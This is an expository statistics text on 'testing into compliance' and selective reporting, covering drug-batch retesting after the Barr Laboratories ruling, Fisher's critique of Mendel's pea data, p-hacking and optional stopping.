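In pharmaceutical quality control, passing a test is worth a lot of money. Before a manufacturer releases a batch of tablets, a laboratory measures the active ingredient, and the result must fall within a specification such as 90% to 110% of the labelled amount. This works like a test of fit, although nobody needs to calculate a p-value. The hypothesis is that the batch is good, and the manufacturer hopes not to reject it.

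Retesting can be legitimate. According to *A History of the OOS Problem* (BioPharm International, 2007), where OOS means "out of specification", laboratories usually set the acceptable range at two standard deviations either side of the mean, so about 5% of results will fall outside it even when nothing is wrong with the product. Destroying a good batch because of one unlucky measurement would be wasteful. Retesting becomes abuse when a laboratory repeats the test until a result passes and then ignores the failures, a practice known in the industry as testing into compliance. *A History of the OOS Problem* mentions cases with seven or eight retests. If a batch is bad enough to fail 90% of independent tests, it has a 57% chance of passing at least one of eight.

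A federal court considered this practice when the US government sought an injunction against the drug manufacturer Barr Laboratories. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.*, Judge Wolin (1993) examined the company's written retesting rule. If a sample failed a chemical test and the laboratory found no clear error, two other analysts retested the same sample. If both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the limits, Barr released the batch.

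Barr's rule is much stricter than testing until something passes. If the tests are independent and we ignore the condition on the average, a borderline batch that passes half of its tests would get through a single test 50% of the time, Barr's rule 62.5% of the time, and a rule of stopping at the first pass within three tests 87.5% of the time. For a batch that passes only 10% of its tests, the figures are 10%, 10.9% and 27%. Barr's rule therefore raised the chance of passing only slightly for very bad batches and more for borderline ones.

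The court was worried about doubtful batches. An expert had pointed out that results of 89, 91 and 91 would satisfy the rule, although they give little assurance that the true value is above 90. Wolin held that a company cannot justify releasing a batch when only half or two thirds of its tests pass. He also held that retesting cannot go on indefinitely and that the written procedure must include a point at which testing ends.

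He also rejected the government's position that one failing result should be enough to fail a batch unless the company can explain it away, and he left the number of retests to scientific judgment. Some companies still concluded that seven passes cancel one failure. BioPharm International attributes this rule to the judge and calls it scientifically baseless. In the ruling, the figure appears only in a footnote, which cites testimony that five passes out of six would not be enough but seven out of eight possibly would. In the main text, the judge calls any inflexible retesting rule inappropriate.

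The government asked for the recall of fifteen batches, and Wolin ordered twelve recalled. Eight of the twelve had failed both the first test and the retests, but Barr had released them because fresh samples passed. Another of the twelve was a batch of aspirin with codeine. One of the first ten tablets contained 64.8% of the labelled codeine, when no tablet was supposed to fall below 75%. Barr tested fifty more, all of which passed, and released the batch. But the test was meant to find out whether the tablets varied, and fifty good tablets don't show that the bad result was a mistake.

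The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, took up the ruling within months. Its *Guide to Inspections of Pharmaceutical Quality Control Laboratories* (1993) told inspectors that companies with an unexplained failure could not do two retests and release the batch based on the average of the three results. The FDA issued final guidance for companies in 2006 and revised it in 2022. *FDA updates guidance on evaluating out-of-specification results for drugs* (Eglovitch, 2022) reported that the changes were mostly minor.

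The current version, FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), is not legally binding, but it recommends that companies set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it in response to the results. Unless they can identify a laboratory error, they have no scientific basis for discarding the first result in favour of later passes, and they should report and consider every result.

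A batch that fails one test may still be acceptable. In one of the agency's examples, the first result is 89.5% against a lower limit of 90%, and seven retests all fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. If a full investigation finds nothing wrong with how the batch was made, and the other tests agree with the retests, the company might reasonably release it. This differs from testing into compliance because the people making the decision see all eight results.

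The FDA is more cautious about averaging than the coin example would suggest. It warns that 89, 90 and 91 have the same average as 80, 85 and 105, and tells companies not to average a failing result with its retests. BioPharm International objects that averaging is the standard way to estimate a single quantity, and that the standard deviation will show the spread. Averaging makes sense for a well-mixed solution, because repeated tests are like repeated tosses of one coin. It is wrong for tablets that may differ from one another, because the laboratory is looking for those differences.

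BioPharm International also argues that the duty to investigate before any retest leads laboratories to blame laboratory error, because they want to keep investigations short. Repeated claims of error then become another way to test into compliance. This is plausible, though the article gives no figures for it. The court and the FDA also don't establish how common it is for firms to repeat tests until they pass. The ruling concerns one company, and the FDA says only that its inspections have found "some firms" doing it.

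### Tests that the groups were alike at the start

Published research gives some indication of how often researchers repeat a step until the test passes. When researchers assign subjects to groups at random, they often test whether the groups differed before the treatment began. They hope for a large p-value, because reviewers may question a significant difference. If the assignment was random, the null hypothesis is true by design, so 5% of these tests should come out significant at the 0.05 level.

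Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, checked this in behavioural ecology. They examined 1,805 articles published in three journals between 1990 and 2018, and found 250 that reported usable tests of this kind, 510 tests in all. A typical test would compare the body size of males in the treatment and control groups of an experiment on mating success. Only four articles (1.6%) reported any significant difference. At a rate of 5%, we would expect 12.5, and the probability of a discrepancy this large by chance is 0.005. The true expected number is higher than 12.5, because an article with several tests has more than a 5% chance of containing a significant one.

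They also looked for a pile-up of p-values just above 0.05, which they expected if researchers were adding or removing a few subjects at a time until the difference stopped being significant. They found none, and values between 0.05 and 0.10 were scarce too. This is evidence against small adjustments repeated until the test passes, but it doesn't rule out repetition like that in the coin example, because someone who draws completely new groups after each failure will get passing p-values spread evenly between 0.05 and 1. Chuard and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that researchers left out unwelcome tests.

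Some of the gap may be innocent:

- Up to 371 other articles measured the relevant variables but reported no test. Their authors may never have run one. That would cause no bias unless they skipped the test because the groups looked different.
- Many articles gave only "not significant" or "P > 0.05" for some results. This could thin out the exact p-values just above 0.05, but it can't explain why only four articles reported a significant difference.
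- Some researchers balance their groups deliberately, for instance by ranking the animals by size and dealing them out in turn. Significant differences in size are then much rarer than 5%, so any such studies that slipped into the sample would lower the count.

*Examining Selection Pressures in the Publication Process* (Snyder and Zhuo, 2023) has a much larger collection, with 29,776 tests from 893 economics articles published in 59 journals between 2005 and 2015. Snyder and Zhuo call these "sniff tests", because rejecting the null hypothesis is bad news for the author and the standards for passing are informal. About a quarter are tests of balance between the groups in randomised trials. The rest include placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, such as in a period before a policy began.

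The randomised trials were chosen mainly from cases where the researchers probably could not improve the balance, such as those where a public lottery decided who got the treatment. The table gives the share of p-values in each interval, with each published table of tests counting equally.

| P-value | Expected if uniform | Balance tests in these trials | All sniff tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 5% | 4.6% | 9.9% |
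| 0.05 to 0.10 | 5% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 5% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 5% | 5.4% | 4.7% |

In the balance tests, the shortage is mostly between 0.05 and 0.15, and the share below 0.05 is nearly normal. Stopping at the first pass would not produce this pattern, at least with a cutoff of 0.05. An estimated third or so of the balance tests with p-values below 0.15 are missing, 31% if researchers turned the missing results into larger p-values and 34% if the results vanished. Both estimates assume that failed randomisation is rare. There is also an excess of p-values above 0.85, where some of the missing ones may have moved. This looks a little more like reporting the best of several attempts, but it doesn't show whether anyone made several attempts.

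The restriction to lotteries and similar cases matters because repeating until the test passes can be legitimate. In re-randomisation, researchers redraw the groups until they look alike, before treating anyone. No outcomes exist yet, so the researchers aren't hiding unfavourable findings, and statisticians recommend the method. Stratification (randomising separately within similar subgroups) and matching similar subjects in pairs also make significant differences between groups rarer. Oddly, in the trials where researchers used these methods or might have used them, Snyder and Zhuo found p-values close to uniform, with more significant ones than in the restricted sample. So deliberate balancing is a good reason to expect a shortage of significant p-values in general, but it doesn't explain the one they found.

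The placebo and other tests show no overall shortage of significant results. Among tests where the researchers had not matched their subjects, 17% of the p-values are below 0.15, compared with 15% under a uniform distribution, and there is a marked excess below 0.05. Some of these studies must really have had the problem that the test was meant to detect. As with the 0.45 coin, a false hypothesis adds small p-values while selection removes them. If selection removed these tests at the same rate as the balance tests, then at least 40% of the p-values below 0.15 came from real flaws rather than bad luck. The researchers described the result as a pass or put it down to chance in 52% of the cases with p-values below 0.15, which is only narrowly compatible with the estimate that up to 60% were due to bad luck.

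## Mendel's pea counts and the fit that looked too good

Mendel grew his peas between 1856 and 1863 and published the counts in 1866. He followed seven traits with two forms each, such as round or wrinkled seeds and green or yellow pods. When he crossed a pure round line with a pure wrinkled one, all the offspring were round. When these hybrids fertilised themselves, about a quarter of the next generation was wrinkled.

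In modern terms, each plant has two copies of a gene and passes on one of them at random. A hybrid has one round and one wrinkled copy, so a quarter of its offspring get two wrinkled copies. Only those look wrinkled, which gives the 3:1 ratio of round to wrinkled. Among the round offspring, a third have two round copies and breed true, and the rest are hybrids, so the expected ratio of hybrids to true-breeders is 2:1. A test of either ratio is a test of fit, so a close match gives a large p-value.

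### Fisher's total

In 1936 Fisher measured how far all of Mendel's counts were from the predicted ones. He used chi-square, which for a result with two categories is z². Mendel counted 5,474 round seeds out of 7,324, where the theory predicts 5,493. The standard deviation is 37 seeds, so z is −0.51 and chi-square is 0.26. If the theory is right, chi-square averages 1 for each independent comparison. Fisher found 84 such comparisons in Mendel's paper, so the total should have been about 84, with a standard deviation of 13, but it was 41.6. By Fisher's calculation, a fit at least this good would occur about 7 times in 100,000. Pires and Branco simulated the whole set of experiments a million times and got about 2 in 100,000.

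Fisher sorted the comparisons into six groups, and all six chi-squared totals were below their expected values, so no single experiment accounts for the close fit. The most extreme total was 3.7, where 15 was expected, and it came from crosses designed to reveal what the egg and pollen cells carried.

According to Radick (2022), in *Mendel the fraud?*, the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon found the same closeness before Fisher, in 1901, and wrote to a colleague that Mendel was "either a black liar, or a wonderful man". Fisher mentioned Weldon's odds in a student talk in 1911. In a 2018 paper quoted in lecture slides from the University of Washington, Kadane and Wang objected that Fisher chose to test for a suspiciously small chi-square after Weldon had pointed to one in the same data, though they did not dispute Fisher's conclusion. Doubling Fisher's probability, to allow for a test that could have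 looked for either a very small or a very large chi-square, still leaves it at about 1 in 7,000.

The 2:1 experiments troubled Fisher for a second reason. To test whether a plant was a hybrid, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and classed it as true-breeding if all ten showed the dominant form (the one that hybrids show). But all ten offspring of a hybrid will show that form with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, so Mendel should have mistaken some hybrids for true-breeders. Piegorsch (1990), in *Fisher's Contributions to Genetics and Heredity*, explains that this raises the expected number classed as true-breeding, out of 600 plants, from 200 to 222.5. Mendel reported 201, which seemed to agree with the ratio he expected instead of the one he should have found. Fisher put the odds of such a fortunate deviation at 1 in 29.

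This second argument is much weaker than the first. Fairbanks and Rytting (2001), in *Mendelian Controversies*, point out that the probability rises from 1 in 29 to about 1 in 7.6 if we test the six experiments separately and add up the results. They also think Mendel probably sowed more than ten seeds per plant and thinned the seedlings. He could have scored height and flower colour (which shows as pigment on the young stem) before thinning, so that he misclassified fewer hybrids.

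Even if Fisher's ratio of 1.70:1 was right, these experiments were unlikely to reveal it. With 100 plants, a test of 2:1 has only about 13% power against that ratio, so the 2:1 prediction would pass about 87% of the time without any selection. If Mendel had repeated each failed experiment once and reported the better result, it would pass about 98% of the time.

Fisher wrote to a colleague that Mendel's data "must be practically all faked", but he believed Mendel was honest. In print, he suggested that an assistant had known too well what Mendel expected.

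### The 84 p-values and the one-repeat rule

In 1986 the statistician A. W. F. Edwards rearranged the data into 84 results with two categories each. Pires and Branco made a similar list and calculated a p-value for every result. The smallest is 0.114. If Mendel had done each experiment once and reported everything, about eight of the 84 p-values should be below 0.1, and the chance that none would be is about 1 in 7,000. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of all 84 against the uniform distribution gives p = 0.0036. A false theory can't explain this shortage of small p-values, because it would produce too many of them.

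Pires and Branco then asked whether their one-repeat rule, model A, could have produced this list. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, and 0.201 fit Mendel's p-values best, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.094 to 0.362. They did the same for model B, in which the experimenter chooses at random which experiments to repeat, and estimated that he would have to repeat about 45% of them.

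The table compares the numbers of p-values in their list with the numbers expected under each account. The last column, added as an extra comparison, shows the numbers expected if Mendel left nothing out but someone moved every count 30% of the way towards the predicted value.

| P-value | Mendel's results | Single runs | Model A, threshold 0.2 | Model B, 45.5% repeated | Every count moved 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
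| Below 0.2 | 5 | 16.8 | 3.4 | 10.7 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 15 | 16.8 | 20.2 | 13.7 | 13.6 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 26 | 16.8 | 20.2 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 16 | 16.8 | 20.2 | 19.9 | 22.1 |
| Above 0.8 | 22 | 16.8 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 23.7 |

Model A fits well. The largest gap between its distribution and Mendel's is 0.06, which has a p-value of 0.88, but this overstates the fit because Pires and Branco chose the threshold to make the gap small. The rule also removes Fisher's anomaly. With this threshold, the 84 chi-squares should add up to about 43, with a standard deviation of 5.5. Mendel's total is 41.3 in this arrangement of the data. The probability of a total at least that large falls from 0.99998 to 0.66, which is ordinary. It is 0.12 at the highest threshold in the confidence interval and 0.99 at the lowest, where the fit would still look rather too good.

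Model B fits Mendel's data worse than model A because most of its repeats are of results that were already good. Its expected total is about 60, and the probability of a total at least as large as Mendel's is 0.97. It also gives only a 0.6% chance that none of the 84 p-values would be below 0.1, compared with 43% for model A. Explaining Mendel's data therefore requires a process that acts mainly on bad results. Repeating experiments at random and keeping the better result would not be enough.

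But the last column fits about as well as model A, and it involves no repeats. The 30% was chosen to match Mendel's total, just as Pires and Branco chose 0.201 to match his p-values. So model A's good fit shows that the rule could explain the data, but it is no evidence that Mendel followed that rule rather than some other habit with a similar effect. Choosing between them requires evidence other than the p-values.

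### What Mendel wrote about repeats

Mendel describes one repeat in his paper. When he tested the 2:1 ratio for pod colour, he got 60 hybrids and 40 true-breeders. He remarked that this was the greatest departure in the series, repeated the experiment, and got 65 and 35. The first result has a p-value of 0.157, which is below the estimated threshold. No other p-value among the 15 single-trait results is below 0.2, so this was the only single-trait experiment he would have had to repeat under the rule.

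However, he published both results, contrary to the second half of the rule, and both are among the 84. If he hid other first attempts, he still reported this one.

Mendel certainly did not publish the numbers from all his experiments. Fairbanks and Rytting think that he crossed plants differing in every combination of two or three of his seven traits, but he gave full counts for only one cross with two traits and one with three. In a letter to the botanist Carl Nägeli, he mentioned a cross with four traits that is missing from the paper. He also left out his data on flowering time and flower stalk length. Fairbanks and Rytting consider selective presentation the simplest explanation of the close fit, and Pires and Branco cite similar passages to support their model.

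The passages show that Mendel left experiments out, but not that he did so because the results fitted his theory badly, which the explanation requires. He wrote that the unreported crosses with two and three traits "all yielded approximately the same results". Pires and Branco think the missing results were probably worse, but this is a guess. Mendel told Nägeli that the paper was the unchanged text of a lecture, which would be another reason to be brief.

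Mendel also said that the unreported crosses used fewer plants. Ellis and colleagues quote his remark that results from small numbers could "deviate not insignificantly" from the expected ratio, and they think this helps to explain why the published data fit so well. But leaving out small experiments doesn't by itself make the rest fit better, because a true theory's p-values have nearly the same distribution at any sample size. The omissions matter only if Mendel chose which small experiments to drop because they fit badly.

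### Omitted results or adjusted counts

Edwards plotted the 84 z-values against a normal curve and concluded from the shape that someone had probably adjusted results towards the prediction, rather than just leaving out the worst ones. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld reached the same conclusion from the p-values. Their conclusions were a major argument against selective reporting in *Ending the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, the 2008 book they wrote with three co-authors.

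Pires and Branco replied by simulating 100 sets of z-values under model A. Mendel's values looked much more like these than like sets simulated without selection. The shape Edwards saw is therefore compatible with choosing the better of two runs, but the last column of the table suggests it is also compatible with adjustment.

Seidenfeld (1998), in *P's in a Pod*, defends Mendel on other grounds. He argues, among other things, that Fisher ignored sequential features of the experiments (later steps that depended on earlier ones) and that Fisher's way of pooling the results is open to debate.

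Model A is also hard to square with how Mendel worked in practice, because the 84 results did not come from 84 separate experiments. Twenty-six of them come from a single cross with three traits, and Mendel could not have replaced one poor result without redoing the whole cross. Another 20 are counts from individual plants, which he presented as the first ten in each of two experiments. With a threshold of 0.2, the rule implies that about 17 of the 84 first results fell below the threshold and were each given a second attempt, and it is hard to see how he could have done that one result at a time.

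Selecting whole crosses would have had less effect. The two-trait and three-trait crosses each have an overall p-value of about 0.95. Repeating crosses that fit poorly removes low p-values, but it raises the chance of a p-value above 0.95 only from 5% to 6%. Pires and Branco call their model an idealisation, and the way the data divide into experiments suggests that it is fairly far from what happened.

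In *Are Mendel's Data Reliable?*, the pea geneticist Weeden (2016) compared four explanations for the close fit. He rejected the idea that pea plants naturally produce ratios closer to 3:1 than chance would, because the evidence suggested the opposite. He found considerable evidence that Mendel had omitted results, but concluded that the omissions could not account for such a close fit. The remaining explanations were biased scoring of doubtful plants and deliberate falsification, which his analysis could not clearly distinguish. Sussmilch, Ross and Reid (2022), in *Mendel*, report that Weeden found the fit closer in the traits he considered ambiguous, as we would expect if Mendel or a helper put doubtful peas in whichever category brought the counts closer to the expected ratio.

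In the large experiments, very little bias of this kind would be enough to improve the fit. In the count of 7,324 seeds, one standard deviation is 37 seeds, or half a percent. Someone who had a few dozen doubtful seeds and knew the running total could easily bring the result closer to 3:1 without feeling dishonest. In the tests with 100 plants, a shift of one standard deviation would take about five plants, which is harder to do by accident.

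Fairbanks and Rytting doubt that misclassification had much effect. The five traits of the grown plant are hard to misclassify because each shows up in several places on the plant. Seed colour is the most doubtful, since green seeds can turn yellow if left in the sun, but Mendel wrote that mistakes were easy to avoid with practice. He also grew many of the seeds and saw their offspring, which would have exposed errors. These are good reasons to think that errors were rare, but weaker evidence that they were too rare to matter, because even a few errors could affect the fit in the large seed counts.

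### Regrouping the data

Ellis and colleagues deny that there is anything to explain. Noel Ellis, the lead author, told the John Innes Centre's *Factcheck study shows that Mendel’s statistics add up* that Fisher and Edwards "got it wrong". Their main argument is that earlier analyses left out some of Mendel's worst results. To illustrate how much individual plants could vary, Mendel described four extreme ones:

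- 43 round seeds and 2 wrinkled
- 14 round and 15 wrinkled
- 32 yellow and 1 green
- 20 yellow and 19 green

Adding these four to Edwards's list gives 88 results. Their chi-squares sum to 86 or 91, depending on how one treats the three-trait cross. Both sums are very close to the expected 88.

The four plants account for nearly all of the increase in the total. Their chi-squares are about 10.1, 11.0, 8.5 and 11.7, or 41 together, so the other 84 results still add up to only 45 to 50. Mendel chose these plants because they were the extremes in experiments with hundreds of plants, so they can't be treated as a random sample. Adding the most extreme values can bring the total up to the expected level, but the list is still just as short of moderately large values.

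Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that someone could object to the four plants on these grounds, but reply that the 20 ordinary example plants are not a random selection either. They therefore also analyse the 64 results that remain when all individual plants are left out. They sort the chi-squares into ranges and find no significant departure from the expected pattern. But Fisher's table already gives a total chi-square without the individual plants, which is 29.1 where 64 is expected. Pires and Branco's recalculation gives a probability of about 5 in 100,000 for a fit that good. Sorting chi-squares into ranges is less sensitive than adding them up when the question is whether deviations are generally too small.

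The 2:1 results offer a better argument in Mendel's favour. With a plain 2:1 ratio, their average chi-square in Pires and Branco's list is 0.63, below the expected 1. Using Fisher's corrected ratio where it applies, Sussmilch and colleagues calculate from Ellis's data that the 27 comparisons of this kind have an average of 0.90. So these results may not be unusually close to the truth. But the other 57 results, to which Fisher's correction does not apply, have an average of only 0.43.

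Mendel may have scored two traits on the same plants, but this would affect only a few of the 2:1 results, and it can't explain why the rest deviate so little from the expected ratios. On balance, regrouping reduces the anomaly but doesn't remove it.

### How the dispute arose, and whether two categories were enough

Radick explains why Fisher's 1936 argument became a public controversy only decades later. For years, textbooks used Fisher's analysis mainly to teach the chi-square test. Then the Soviet Union officially rejected Mendelian genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's theories, and from 1948 Western geneticists had a political reason to keep quiet about flaws in Mendel's data. They began to discuss the flaws openly around the centenary of Mendel's work in 1965 and 1966, when the conflict had eased. In the 1970s, scientific fraud scandals brought the problem to a wider public, and Mendel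 began to appear in lists of famous cheats. This history helps to explain why so much of the literature is about Mendel's character, but it is not evidence about whether his counts are too good.

Radick thinks the choice between luck and bias is sterile. He revives Weldon's view that the trouble comes from having only two categories. Real peas vary, and an observer who has to call each one yellow or green will find some doubtful and may settle those in favour of the theory. Radick would prefer biologists to study the variation itself.

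Sussmilch and colleagues reject the broader challenge to Mendel's categories. They crossed a pure yellow line with a pure green one, and the second-generation seeds were clearly either yellow or green once they had removed part of the seed coat. Tall and dwarf plants were also easy to tell apart, even in a cross where the parent lines overlapped in height. They accept that some individuals can be ambiguous, and hope the debate about the data will now end.

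These two positions are more compatible than they look. If half a percent of seeds were doubtful, an observer could classify them in a way that brought a large count noticeably closer to 3:1, while anyone looking at a tray of the seeds would still see two distinct groups. Such rare doubtful cases could produce the fit that troubled Fisher while barely changing the ratio.

Mendel's largest counts would also have supported the theory without selection. If the true share of round seeds had been 73% instead of 75%, an experiment with 7,324 seeds would have rejected the 3:1 ratio about 97% of the time. Even if he had repeated the experiment once and reported the better result, the 3:1 ratio would have passed only about 5% of the time. Later experiments found the ratio again. Radick mentions that in 1949 the biologist Julian Huxley combined Mendel's counts of seed colour with those of seven later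 investigators. In more than 200,000 seeds, the ratio of yellow to green was 3.003 to 1.

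## Searching for a small p-value when no effect exists

Mendel had reason to prefer large p-values because his theory was the null hypothesis in his tests, whereas a researcher who tests for an effect wants small ones. Suppose the theory is that a drug lowers blood pressure, but the drug does nothing. The null hypothesis is then true, so p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a single study has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

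If no effect exists and a researcher does k independent studies, the chance that none of them gives p < 0.05 is 0.95^k, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^k. That is 23% for 5 studies, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. A researcher who continues until one study gives p < 0.05 needs 1/0.05 = 20 studies on average, by the same argument as for repeating until a test of fit passes. About half of these researchers will finish by their fourteenth study.

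These figures include significant results in either direction, and in half of these the useless drug will seem to raise blood pressure. If only a reduction counts as a success, each study has a 2.5% chance, the average wait is 40 studies, and the chance of at least one success in 20 studies falls from 64% to 40%. A researcher who is willing to rewrite the theory after seeing the result can count either direction, which brings the chance back to 64%.

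The same problem can arise when many researchers each run one experiment. In *Why Many Scientific Articles are Wrong*, Friedman points out that if a hundred researchers each test one false theory once, about five will get results significant at the 5% level. If journals publish only those five results, the published record looks the same as if one person had run all hundred studies and reported only those five.

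### The smallest of k p-values

Someone who does a fixed number of studies and reports the best one reports the smallest of k p-values. The smallest is above x only if all k are above x, which has probability (1 − x)^k when there is no effect. So its cumulative distribution function is

1 − (1 − x)^k.

When no effect exists, the distribution of the smallest of k p-values is the mirror image of x^k, the distribution of the largest of k p-values for a true theory in a test of fit. The smallest p-value has a mean of 1/(k + 1), or 0.09 for ten studies. With 20 studies of a useless drug, it is below 0.01 in 18% of cases and below 0.001 in 2%.

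In Pires and Branco's model, repeating the experiment once raises the false theory's chance of success from 5% to 9.75%, just under double.

Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gives the reported p-values a different distribution. As with stopping at the first pass in a test of fit, the reported run has the same distribution as any other successful run. When no effect exists, p-values are uniform between 0 and 1, so the reported ones are uniform between 0 and 0.05. A fifth of them are below 0.01, and another fifth are between 0.04 and 0.05.

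*Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (McCloskey and Michaillat, 2023) models a scientist with limited money and patience who repeats an experiment until it gives a significant result. Each attempt carries a fixed risk that the resources run out before it is finished. If that risk is 20% and there is no effect, the scientist starts 4.2 experiments on average, and 21% of the reported tests are significant instead of 5%. With a risk of 10%, the figures are 6.9 experiments and 34%. With no risk, the scientist runs 20 experiments on average and always gets a significant result.

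The 20% comes from data on several thousand approved medical studies, about a fifth of which either never started or ended before anyone could analyse them. This only loosely matches the quantity in the model, because how often approved trials fail to start or finish is weak evidence of how many unreported trials a determined researcher could run. The 21% is therefore better read as an illustration than as an estimate for medicine.

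By contrast, when the effect is real and the study has 80% power, the scientist in the same model needs fewer than 1.25 experiments on average, because the first one usually gives a significant result. McCloskey and Michaillat infer that when scientists repeat experiments many times, either the effect is absent or the studies are too small to find it reliably.

### Larger samples stop protecting the reader

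In a test of fit, a large sample was the reader's main defence, because it made each run more likely to reject a false theory.

When a false theory predicts an effect that does not exist, a test for that effect still supports the theory in 5% of runs. In both this test and a test of fit, the expected number of runs needed to get a supporting result is 1/(1 − P), where P is the chance that a run goes against the false theory. In a test of fit, P is the power, which approaches 1 as the sample grows, so the expected number of runs grows too. In a test for an effect, P stays at 0.95 because the conventional significance cutoff is 0.05, so the expected number of runs is 20 at any sample size.

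The table compares the two cases. In the second column, someone who believes the coin is fair tosses a 0.45 coin. In the other columns, which use the normal approximation, someone who believes the coin is biased tosses a fair one.

| Tosses per run | Runs until a 0.45 coin passes as fair | Runs until a fair coin passes as biased | Tosses that takes | Average bias then reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
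| 100 | 1.2 | 20 | 2,000 | 11.7 points |
| 400 | 2.1 | 20 | 8,000 | 5.8 points |
| 1,000 | 8.8 | 20 | 20,000 | 3.7 points |
| 2,500 | 890 | 20 | 50,000 | 2.3 points |

With small samples, the test for an effect is harder to cheat than the test of fit. The two are equally hard to cheat at about 1,300 tosses per run, where a test of fit has 95% power against the 0.45 coin and either believer has a 5% chance of success per run. With more tosses, the believer in the fair coin soon has almost no chance, while the believer in the biased coin still has a 5% chance per run.

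In the right-hand columns, making each run 25 times as long makes the total number of tosses 25 times as large. In the test of fit, the same change multiplied the total by more than 18,000. A proportional increase is no great obstacle when tosses are easy to make, but it may be enough by itself to prevent the search when each toss is a patient in a clinical trial, since few sponsors can pay for 20 large trials in order to publish one.

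A larger sample also shrinks the spurious effect. A significant result lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero (the standard error is the typical chance error of an estimate), and when there is no effect, significant results lie 2.34 standard errors away on average. Quadrupling the sample size halves the standard error, so it also halves the average spurious effect. This helps when a small effect would be unimportant. Readers can ignore a drug that appears to lower blood pressure by a trivial amount. But if the claim is that someone can influence a coin by concentrating on it, a bias of one percentage point would be as astonishing as a bias of ten, so a smaller estimate does not make the false result less misleading.

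All this assumes that the effect is exactly zero. Meehl worried that it seldom is, and when it isn't, larger samples make a false theory more likely to look confirmed. Suppose a trivial flaw in a coin makes it land heads 50.1% of the time. With 100 tosses, a believer in mental influence gets a significant result about 5% of the time. With a million tosses, the figure is about 52%, and the result nearly always favours heads. Two honest runs will then usually produce at least one significant result.

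### What selection does to a real effect

Selection also distorts results when the theory is right. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 3 mmHg (millimetres of mercury), and a trial compares 50 treated patients with 50 untreated ones. If readings vary between patients with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 15 × √(2/50) = 3 mmHg. The true effect is therefore one standard error from zero, and the trial has about 17% power.

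To reach the 5% level, the trial must show a difference of at least 1.96 × 3 = 5.9 mmHg. Every significant trial of this size therefore overstates the true effect or, in just under 1% of cases, gets its direction wrong. Significant trials that get the direction right report an average reduction of 7.5 mmHg, two and a half times the true effect.

With 500 patients in each group, the power is 89% and the average significant estimate is 3.2 mmHg. Most trials are significant at this size, so keeping only the significant ones excludes few. The exaggeration is worst when power is low, because then only estimates that are unusually large by chance reach significance.

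This can happen without any repetition. A researcher who runs one trial and publishes it only if it is significant produces the same average estimate, 7.5 mmHg, as one who repeats the trial until it is significant, because in both cases the published trial is selected only for being significant. Reporting the best of several trials would push the estimate up further.

When a useless drug is tested in trials with 50 patients per group, the significant results that favour it show an average effect of 7.0 mmHg. A reader who sees only the significant trials could hardly tell this drug from the one that works. The size of a published effect is poor evidence that the effect exists if the study was too small for a modest effect to reach significance.

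### Adding data to one growing sample

So far, each repetition has started with new data, and the researcher has discarded the failures. In optional stopping, the researcher instead tests the data as they accumulate, stops if the p-value is below 0.05, and otherwise adds more data to the same sample. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, describes this practice in laboratories. Investigators guess at a sample size, find that the result is not quite significant, do a few more experiments, and test again, until the result is significant or they give up. The experimenters were surprised when he objected.

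Their surprise is understandable, because with optional stopping the final report still contains every observation. But it omits the rule for when to stop, and researchers calculate the p-value as if they had fixed the sample size from the start.

In 1969 Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe calculated how often repeated tests on accumulating data produce at least one significant result when the null hypothesis is true. The table compares their results for normally distributed data, tested at the 5% level after each equal-sized batch is added, with the chance of at least one significant result from the same number of separate studies, each using new data.

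| Number of tests | At least one significant, fresh studies | At least one significant, one growing sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

McPherson presented the problem to medical readers in 1974. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, he too showed that ten unadjusted tests raise the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%.

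The rates rise more slowly than for fresh studies because successive tests share most of their data. If a fair coin gives 58 heads in its first 100 tosses (p about 0.11), the next 100 must include at least 56 heads to reach the 114 needed for significance over 200 tosses, which has a probability of about 14%. If the first 100 gave exactly 50 heads, the next 100 would have to include 64 or more, or 36 or fewer, and the probability is below 1%. A fresh study has a 5% chance of significance in either case. A researcher who adds data after a near miss and starts again after a result close to 50% heads will therefore reach significance more often than either column of the table shows.

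Ludbrook also gives the 1969 figures for outcomes with two possible values, which are much lower, at 5.5% after ten tests and 22.7% after a hundred. They are lower because these tests came after every observation. Even five heads in a row from a fair coin have an exact p-value of 0.0625, so none of the first five tests can be significant. With 100 tosses between tests, this limit disappears and the figures for normal data apply fairly well.

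Ludbrook defends one version of the practice. If investigators reach their planned sample size and find p just above 0.05, he considers it reasonable to re-estimate the sample size they need and continue, and he reports an argument that the final p-value then needs no adjustment. This argument is hard to accept because the investigators would have stopped if the first test had been significant, so they have two chances to get a significant result. If the second batch is as large as the first, the false-positive rate is about 8%, a modest increase over 5% that the reported p-value doesn't reflect.

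### Looking without limit

The percentages in the last column of the table can get arbitrarily close to 100%. A researcher who can keep collecting data indefinitely is certain to reach significance eventually, at any significance level, even though no effect exists.

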